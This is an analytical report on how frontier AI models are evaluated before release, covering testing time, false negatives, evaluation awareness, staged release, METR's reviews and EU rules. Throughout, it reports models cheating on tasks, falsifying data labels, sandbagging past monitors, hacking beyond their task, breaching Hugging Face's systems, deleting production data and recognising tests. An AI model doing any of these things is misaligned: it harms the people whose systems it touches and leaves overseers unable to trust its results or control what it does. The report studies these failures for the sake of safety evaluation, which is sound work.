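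OpenAI also revised the GPT-6 Astra card after publication. On September 9, six days after the release, it expanded the section on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. On September 22 it corrected health scores from a misconfigured evaluation. Anthropic likewise corrected its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had described a grading change that the published runs did not yet include. Corrections are normal in documents this long, and both companies recorded them openly. But anyone who relied on OpenAI's card before September 9 had a less cautious account of the alignment results than later readers.

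The clearest case of a missing evaluation is Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not give to AISI before release. Ticong adds that, according to the Financial Times, the decision caused concern within the British government and AISI. The model did have some external testing, and Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment.

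### Testing windows and the pace of development

Evaluators have to keep up with more frequent releases. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and four more models by June 9, or about one a month. These were, in order, Mythos Preview (for selected partners only), Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The system card for Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card.

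OpenAI's major releases were further apart. GPT-5.5 came out in April, GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, and GPT-6 Astra followed eight weeks later.

At those rates, an evaluator that wanted four weeks with each of these models would spend 28 of every 31 days on Anthropic's models and 28 of every 56 on OpenAI's. That would require about 1.4 full-time teams, before any time for Google or other developers. An evaluator could reduce the load by testing small updates less thoroughly, but it would first have to establish that an update was small.

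Companies sometimes delay or stage releases. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability, according to The Next Web (2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. General release followed 13 days after the preview, and the private red-team firms could continue their work in between. But a later launch does not necessarily give every evaluator more time. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra despite the delay.

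Models can also change a great deal from one release to the next. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Sol solved 34 and Astra, released eight weeks later, solved 86. Findings about Sol were therefore a poor guide to what Astra could do.

If progress sped up, a company would give up more of its lead to allow the same testing time. If a company's models began to improve twice as fast, holding back a finished model for four weeks could reduce the company's lead by about as much as eight weeks used to. A checkpoint from four weeks before release would also be further behind the final model, if the company kept training it.

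## What short tests miss, and whether results change releases

A model that passes a test for a dangerous ability may still have that ability. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new models have it, and a test catches half of those and raises no false alarms. Then 950 models pass, including 50 that have the ability, so a model that passes has about a 5% chance of having it. If the test caught 90% of the models with the ability, 910 models would pass, including 10 that have it, and the chance would fall to about 1%.

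Evaluators call the missed cases false negatives. If *p* is the share of models that have the ability and *s* is the share of those that the test catches, the chance that a passing model has the ability is

**p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)**

The fraction is the number of dangerous models that pass divided by the number of all models that pass. A pass becomes less reassuring as models improve. If half of new models had the dangerous ability instead of a tenth, a model that passed the weaker test would have a 33% chance of being dangerous, and one that passed the stronger test would have a 9% chance.

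A second test helps only if it catches dangerous models that the first one missed. If it independently catches half of the 50 missed models, 25 dangerous models remain among the 925 that pass both tests, or just under 3%. If it misses the same 50, the chance that a passing model is dangerous stays at 5%, however often evaluators repeat the test.

Nobody knows *p* or *s* for a real frontier model. To measure *s* directly, evaluators would need models they already knew to be dangerous. The case for longer testing therefore depends on indirect evidence that extra time raises *s*.

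### What more time has turned up

In the best-known example, people who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that they found concerning abilities only after two months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). At that pace, testers given only the days or weeks that miclchen lists for later models would have missed these abilities.

This is weak evidence that every model needs two months. The summary omits what the abilities were and how the testers found them. GPT-4 was also unfamiliar, so the testers may have spent much of the time inventing methods that later evaluators could reuse. The account is better evidence about new kinds of ability, since nobody has a ready-made test for those.

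Anthropic's staff found mistakes late in their evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Anthropic reported that these oversights had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too much on monitoring its written reasoning. It was not confident it had found every such problem. Staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the company announced the model, and a much shorter evaluation might have ended before they found the mistakes.

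Evaluators can also use extra time to repeat a test, which matters when the behaviour is rare. In one of Apollo Research's tasks, GPT-6 Astra did simulated research on the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were enough to detect the behaviour in that model.

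Apollo did this in three days, because computing power can replace some calendar time once a test exists. Repeating one task still provides little information about other situations. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

The number of attempts matters in security testing too. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attacks in OpenAI's own test, compared with 96.23% for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once about 19% of the time against Astra and 98% of the time against Sol. A tester who made only a few attempts could easily conclude that both models were safe.

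These results show how findings increase with the number of attempts, but they do not measure the effect of more hours of expert work. To measure that, researchers would have to give comparable teams different numbers of days with the same model.

Apollo decided not to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. It saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, according to its statement in Anthropic's system card, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that more days on the existing tests would have added little. Apollo needed time to develop new tests, which suggests that experts would use extra days for that purpose.

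### Problems found after release

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with a known gap in its tests. It had tried to measure whether the model could commit a harmful act so rarely that testers would miss it. The staff clearly failed to get the model to perform at its best, so they had less confidence in the result, and they had no replacement test ready.

Five weeks after the release, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risks. METR noted some low-severity misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks with no major incident.

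Public use thus served as part of the test. It exposes a model to far more situations than evaluators can invent, but the company gets this evidence only after deciding to release the model. The evidence is also weak for a model that would do harm only when a rare opportunity arose.

OpenAI built a revealing test for GPT-5.6 Sol only after AI agents running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For the new test, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure, outside the assigned work. Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets 55.4% of the time with its production safeguards off and its reasoning effort at the maximum.

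OpenAI published that figure in September, about two months after Sol's general release. OpenAI had chosen the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. Before that release, the private red-team firms had spent more than a month attacking Sol's safeguards against misuse. More days of that work would probably not have shown what Sol did when stuck on an impossible task.

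Developers also reported after the release that Sol had deleted files and production data, according to the technology news site eWEEK (2026). The reports did not establish a single underlying defect, and some of the developers had given the model extensive permissions. Evaluators had already noticed the general tendency, since METR's report of June 26, the day of Sol's preview release, mentioned cheating and concealed misbehaviour.

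### When more time does not settle the question

METR's attempt to measure Sol's time horizon failed because the model cheated, a problem that more runs could not fix. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

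The estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. More data would have narrowed the uncertainty around the lower estimate but not closed the gap between the two, because the lower one measures how well Sol does the work as intended and the higher one measures how well it gets an accepted answer by any means.

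METR suspects that the wording of tasks and prompts also affects how often a model cheats. Extra weeks would therefore help only if METR used them to redesign the tasks. METR judged Sol's abilities from other evidence, and OpenAI had the right to review its report.

Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem in tests of behaviour, because repeated trials can all miss the same misbehaviour. Ruling out a misbehaviour rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no misbehaviour. If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well whenever it does, only a tenth of the trials are informative, and evaluators need about 30,000. If it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough.

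Evaluators can't measure a model's awareness of being tested just by counting how often it mentions it. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. But when AISI showed it a single test interaction and asked, it recognised the test 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% and 12.5% for the earlier models.

Anthropic tried to get around this by changing the model's internal activity. Its researchers recorded that activity on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation. They subtracted one recording from the other to find a pattern associated with being tested, then weakened that pattern while the model worked.

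Weakening one such pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour, to a rate above Opus 4.5's normal level but below Sonnet 4.5's. The largest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful standing instructions. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

Anthropic offered two explanations for the increase. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, in which case the same suspicion would protect real users. The experiment can't show which is right, partly because the model still showed fairly high rates of unspoken awareness of being tested in the blackmail test after the researchers weakened the pattern.

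A model could also deliberately underperform on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of Opus 4.6's dangerous abilities, and staff checked the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic acknowledged that the check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never put into words. OpenAI later found that Astra could sandbag on request in ways that evaded monitors built to detect it.

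Better test results can be ambiguous. Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to evade detection. METR thought a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not check for this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

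Astra, released ten weeks later, had the kind of results METR had described. It attacked none of OpenAI's planted targets. OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, and its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of those tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra was also much better at controlling its written reasoning. When the reasoning was of similar length, Astra followed instructions about what it should look like 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

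OpenAI had some good evidence for its conclusion that Astra was better aligned. It had built several of the tests after Astra's training ended, so Astra could not have learned them. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement, although Astra may have been aware without mentioning it.

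AISI got less reassuring results from simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra may have done this partly because it suspected a simulation, but AISI's test still found behaviour that OpenAI's test had not found, and that was related to what OpenAI's planted targets were meant to detect.

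### Two releases that test results changed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted it to selected partners. In the company's tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Willison (2026) supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

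Anthropic stated in the system card that its safety framework did not require the restriction, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Outside groups, including government bodies, had also tested the model, and Anthropic says it used their results in its overall risk assessment. But it attributes the decision to restrict the model to what it found in its own testing.

The restriction did not keep this level of ability from the public for long. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company developed its Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with additional safeguards, on June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

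OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra followed its written framework more closely. Under that framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

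In August 2026, OpenAI said its preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By September 1, it had decided that Astra had. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by OpenAI's experts, it also broke through the defences of a web browser and an operating system.

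OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, as a result, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its protections. In tests with jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and at first it limited the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. An earlier two-week pause in some training followed the Hugging Face incident, not a test of Astra.

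The evidence on hacking came mostly from OpenAI's own staff, with one outside contribution from the security company Irregular. Apollo's and AISI's findings on behaviour had less visible effect. OpenAI published them in the system card and released the model. It also released Astra despite finding that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, arguing that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions.

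In both cases, evidence of a dangerous ability changed the release, while uncertain evidence about behaviour did not delay it. One likely reason is that a working attack on a real browser is hard to dispute, whereas misbehaviour in a simulation is easier to question because the model may have detected the simulation.

### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

In another case, an outside evaluator rejected much of a company's reasoning and the model stayed on the market. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed that argument and published its conclusions 13 weeks after the release of Opus 4.6.

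| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 5 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 |
| March 6 | METR receives further evidence from Anthropic and begins its official review |
| March 25 | METR sends Anthropic a draft list of disagreements |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the more capable Mythos Preview |
| April 14 | METR sends a draft review |
| April 27 | METR sends the finished review, with a second version that assumes Anthropic will make corrections |
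| May 8 | METR publishes both versions |

Anthropic's argument depended mainly on its survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was zero, so a survey like this can't establish that a risk is very low.

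Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was that 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It thought the survey's design could still have influenced the answers. The introduction described the survey as a main input for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities that staff did not expect to see in the next three months.

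METR also disagreed with one step in Anthropic's argument, which was that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress could speed up dramatically well before full automation, for example if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations of the model since the release and the absence of credible reports that the model was automating any important field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found useful but not sufficient. The blogger thezvi similarly wrote that releasing Opus 4.6 was correct but that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

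The review had a modest effect on the report and no visible effect on the release. METR wrote the second version of its review expecting Anthropic to correct its account of the missing survey answer. That version kept the criticisms of the survey's design and of the argument about automation. Neither version covered Mythos Preview, which was already a month old when METR published them.

In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic did ask whether AI was speeding up research, as well as whether AI could automate it. It concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic had adopted the framework behind this assessment in February, before METR's review began, so the change was probably not a response to METR. Anthropic published its next risk report in August. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the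 authority to request an external review but had not done so, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Which route to influence the record supports

A finding can delay or stop a release, change the safeguards and terms of access, or inform the public in time to act. The evidence is strongest for changes in safeguards and access. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview and then built a version with more protections, while OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards and restricted its most advanced hacking abilities.

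There is some evidence that test results delay releases, but little that they stop a release altogether. The documented delays lasted weeks or a few months, and the companies' own tests were the main cause. None of these cases shows that an outside evaluator's objection stopped a release. Outsiders may still have had such influence, because a company might quietly fix a problem after a private warning and never say what it would otherwise have done.

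METR's reviews showed the public weaknesses that readers of Anthropic's reports could not have found on their own. The reviews came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, but readers could still apply the criticisms to the company's next report.

AISI's repeated attacks on the safeguards of GPT-5.6 are the clearest case of outside influence before a launch. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response, but it released the model even though AISI was still finding jailbreaks in the last round.

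## Testing earlier, faster and between releases

Evaluators who have too few days before a release can get more done by testing early checkpoints or handing some of the work to AI systems. They can also keep testing after the release. Staged releases and regular assessments of a whole company make the release date less important.

### Early checkpoints

A checkpoint lets evaluators start testing while the company is still training the model or building its safeguards. METR's four weeks of testing GPT-5 began with a checkpoint. How useful the early start is depends on whether the results still hold for the released version, which varies with the type of test.

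SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. The later checkpoint scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test and outperformed every human expert who had taken it. That result probably holds for the released model. SecureBio also found that the checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 had its safety filters on, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how well the released GPT-5.5 would refuse such requests.

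A model's behaviour can also change with little training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's training for good behaviour, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for it. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one used only about 2,400 examples. Trained on those examples, the checkpoint scored 65% on an automated audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour, close to the released model's 72%. An evaluator who had tested the checkpoint three days earlier would have had results for a noticeably different model. This change was an improvement, but the researchers warn that fixing one kind of misbehaviour can make another worse.

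Repeating part of the test on the final version is the most direct way to find out whether a result still holds, although a small repeat catches only large changes. In a hypothetical example, a checkpoint succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and the final model in 33 of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 16. With 1,000 attempts on each version and the same success rates, it runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Computers can run the extra attempts in parallel, so this check can fit into a few days if the test is ready.

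Evaluators also need to know what the company changed in the meantime. METR used such information to extend a finding about GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In August 2025, it had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and escape control. In November, METR saw no changes critical to these risks in the new model's architecture, training incentives, or the tools and access it had. METR still measured the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

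A forecast like this works only while models are well below the dangerous level. Near that level, a small gain late in training could take the model past it. An outside evaluator may also have no way of noticing if the company's account of its changes is incomplete.

### Automated testing

In 2025, METR used an AI reviewer to read GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR, the reviewer detected many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that its measurements and the reviewer's results were not misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take much more work.

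OpenAI has since automated more of the process. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. They take real conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and have the new model replace the older model's last answer. One AI system searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and others count the known kinds. After the release, the researchers check their forecasts by making the same counts on real conversations with the new model.

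They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For types of forbidden content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of 13, about as often as random guessing would be.

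The simulation was less accurate at predicting exact rates. In 11 of 20 categories, its predictions for GPT-5.4 were better than assuming no change, but on average over all 20 they were not. Its typical error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Yet the same method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. The method may therefore be more reliable for discovering a common problem than for deciding whether the problem is rare enough to accept.

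Models rarely seem to recognise the simulation as a test, which is an important advantage. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of conventional tests.

Once OpenAI has built the system, it can cover more situations by using more computing power, without people writing new tests. But it can't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it regards the method as an addition to adversarial testing. Recorded conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the older model lacked.

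Outside evaluators face another difficulty because the conversations are private. OpenAI tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Outsiders could therefore get a useful but rougher forecast without the company's data.

### Solving a set problem and choosing one

The experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 was a small part of the study by Chen and colleagues. In the main part, they used Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour in small, openly available models. These included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five copies worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and shared their results. A separate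 program scored each method and rejected any that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, including on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. The study compared the automated researchers with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

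The comparison favoured the AI systems because, unlike the people, they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and because their winning result was the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. Even so, the study is good evidence that AI can shorten a round of testing and revision when the problem has a clear score. A company could use such a system to repair a model during the testing window, as long as evaluators then had time to check the repair.

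Automated researchers can cheat too. The study's monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from an attempt in which the monitors caught cheating, but the human researchers warn that a system that pursued high scores more strongly could tamper with the evaluation.

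People had also chosen the ten problems and the tests for them. When the automated researchers worked towards a single test, their improvement did not carry over to other tests. The human researchers point out that their system has nothing to work towards when nobody has built a test for a new kind of misbehaviour. They propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic evaluation, but they have not built it.

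AI models are much weaker at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs on which a researcher felt strongly and had scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

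Fable 5's score had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so it may have been no better than chance. Nearly all the other models, including some of the strongest at practical work, were also hard to distinguish statistically from chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The human standard is also uncertain, because researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and without selecting for confidence.

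*IdeaTaste* (2026), published in November, points to a similar weakness in other fields. It gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models chose the same topics and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete plans. This measure could penalise good ideas that people had missed, but the proposals that matched no human paper also did worst in expert reviews.

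Neither study tests how well AI can plan a safety evaluation, so the evidence is indirect. But evaluators face a similar choice when a model behaves strangely and they have three days left. AI systems can run thousands of attempts in that time and sort through the transcripts, but people still need to decide which question to investigate.

### Assessing the company instead of the model

The testing described so far is timed to public release, but METR argues that a powerful model can cause serious harm while only the company has it. Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and run it without safeguards. Employees could misuse it in secret. Or the model could pursue aims of its own, for instance by sabotaging the company's research. METR compares AI development with work on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before anyone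 uses the results. At a minimum, it wants companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

Internal use can begin well before a release, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, and some models remain internal. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for a test. OpenAI (2026) later described the unreleased model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it. The incident also shows that testing a model early carries risks.

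METR's Frontier Risk Report was a trial of a different approach, in which evaluators assess the company at regular intervals. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026, and went through these steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It also supplied private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast development was moving.
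2. METR combined its own tests with this information and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which private information METR could publish.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it.

The tests included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. METR used all the evidence to judge whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. METR considers this kind of assessment "much more promising" for risks from misaligned models than examining a single model at its public release. METR had broad enough access to put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

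The assessment also helped with a later release. According to METR, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI only had to update its answers to key points in the questionnaire from the assessment. Regular assessments can therefore let evaluators gather some of the information they need before the testing window opens.

The main weakness of this approach is that its results come late. METR published the report on May 19, 64 days after the assessment period ended. The companies, which could fix any problems, received their private reports sooner. METR expected the risk to grow within months, so the public conclusion was already becoming outdated when it appeared.

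METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026. The Hugging Face incident, in July, fell between the first exercise and this one. If assessments ended every 26 weeks and each took nine weeks to publish, the newest public findings would be nine weeks old when published and 35 weeks old just before the next set. Evaluators could also respond to major incidents between scheduled exercises, as METR and another research group, Redwood Research, did when they agreed to examine the Hugging Face incident with OpenAI.

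The pilot also depended on the companies' cooperation. METR let any company withdraw silently before that company approved the release of its private information, so readers might never have known. The pilot examined the risk from a company's own AI agents and did not test whether a stranger could get past the safeguards on a public product.

### Staged release

A company can give a model to a limited group and keep testing it before widening access. Users try things that evaluators did not think of, and the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model while relatively few people have it. Trusted partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before its general release, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted to selected partners.

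The first stage can also be very short. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and said all paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days" (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). OpenAI announced the same plan for developers who build the model into their own products (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

A few days of limited use can reveal frequent problems but not rare ones. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 messages, it takes about 300,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A thousand early users sending 20 messages a day each would take 15 days to send that many. A million users would take about 20 minutes at the same rate, but the harm would already be reaching the public. Even these figures assume that someone notices the problem when it occurs.

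The choice of early users also affects which problems are found. Trusted organisations might well have discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes deleted files, because developers came across this in ordinary work. But these organisations are much less likely to include criminals trying to misuse the model. A first stage with few reported problems is therefore better evidence about accidents than about deliberate attacks.

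A more basic objection is that some harms cannot be undone. A staged release is possible only while the model stays on the company's own servers. Even then, withdrawing the model will not erase dangerous instructions that someone has already saved or reverse a completed cyberattack. METR points out that shutting off access stops further misuse through the company's service but does not stop misuse of stolen weights. Staged release works best for harms that start small and show up quickly in the company's records. For catastrophic misuse, a company needs good evidence before the first stage begins.

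### What is left for the final check

The case for relying less on the pre-release window is strongest for a model's abilities and for risks inside the company. Evaluators can measure a model's knowledge of virology on a checkpoint, and a simulation can reveal its more common faults before anyone outside has used it. OpenAI simulated internal use by replaying 120,000 sessions of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent, and found GPT-5.5 more misaligned in most categories. If such work begins early enough, a few extra days before release will add little to what evaluators know about these risks. Those days also come too late to prevent harm from internal use.

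A final check before release is still necessary because the complete product, with all its safeguards, often doesn't exist earlier. Release also exposes the model to attackers who had no access to it before. For this reason, METR accepts that pre-deployment testing is probably necessary, although it criticizes relying on it too heavily.

Earlier work can make this check narrower, so that evaluators spend the last days repeating their most important tests on the final version and attacking its finished safeguards. The company would still need enough time to fix the problems they find, and the evaluators would need enough time to test the fixes, which AISI could not properly do with GPT-5.5.

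## Rules that would set a minimum testing period

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers and a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum both give at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as the time for a proper evaluation. In the United States, a presidential order lets companies offer the government up to 30 days of access to some models. None of these rules forbids an earlier release outright.

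### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The European Commission (2025) published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary way to meet this duty. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

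The 20-business-day figure comes from Appendix 3.4 of the code's safety chapter. Signatories must give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, depending on the risk and how new the method is. The appendix gives 20 days as an example that suits "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", so a company can argue for less time on a familiar test, and an evaluator for more on a new one. The appendix applies to the company's own staff, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to independent external evaluators. Both groups are also entitled to adequate access, information and computing power, so 20 days with a heavily restricted model would not be enough.

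The 20 days don't have to come just before the release. Signatories must finish a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but they can reuse any earlier work that is still valid. Evaluators could spend most of the period on checkpoints, since Appendix 3.4 sets no separate minimum for the final version.

A company may do without external evaluators in two situations. The first is when it looked early for qualified ones, for instance through a public call, and found none. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has gone through the full assessment or that predates the code. To qualify, the new model must create no materially different route to harm and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise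 the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would make the model materially riskier.

Signatories promise to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they set the criteria and make the judgment themselves. The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires them to tell the Commission's AI Office how much time and what other resources the evaluators had. That information goes into a report due by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, preceded by a shorter interim version. The AI Office may therefore learn that the testing was too short only once the model has been released.

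### Enforcement in Europe

A company that has not signed the code must still meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model for its own tests, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion.

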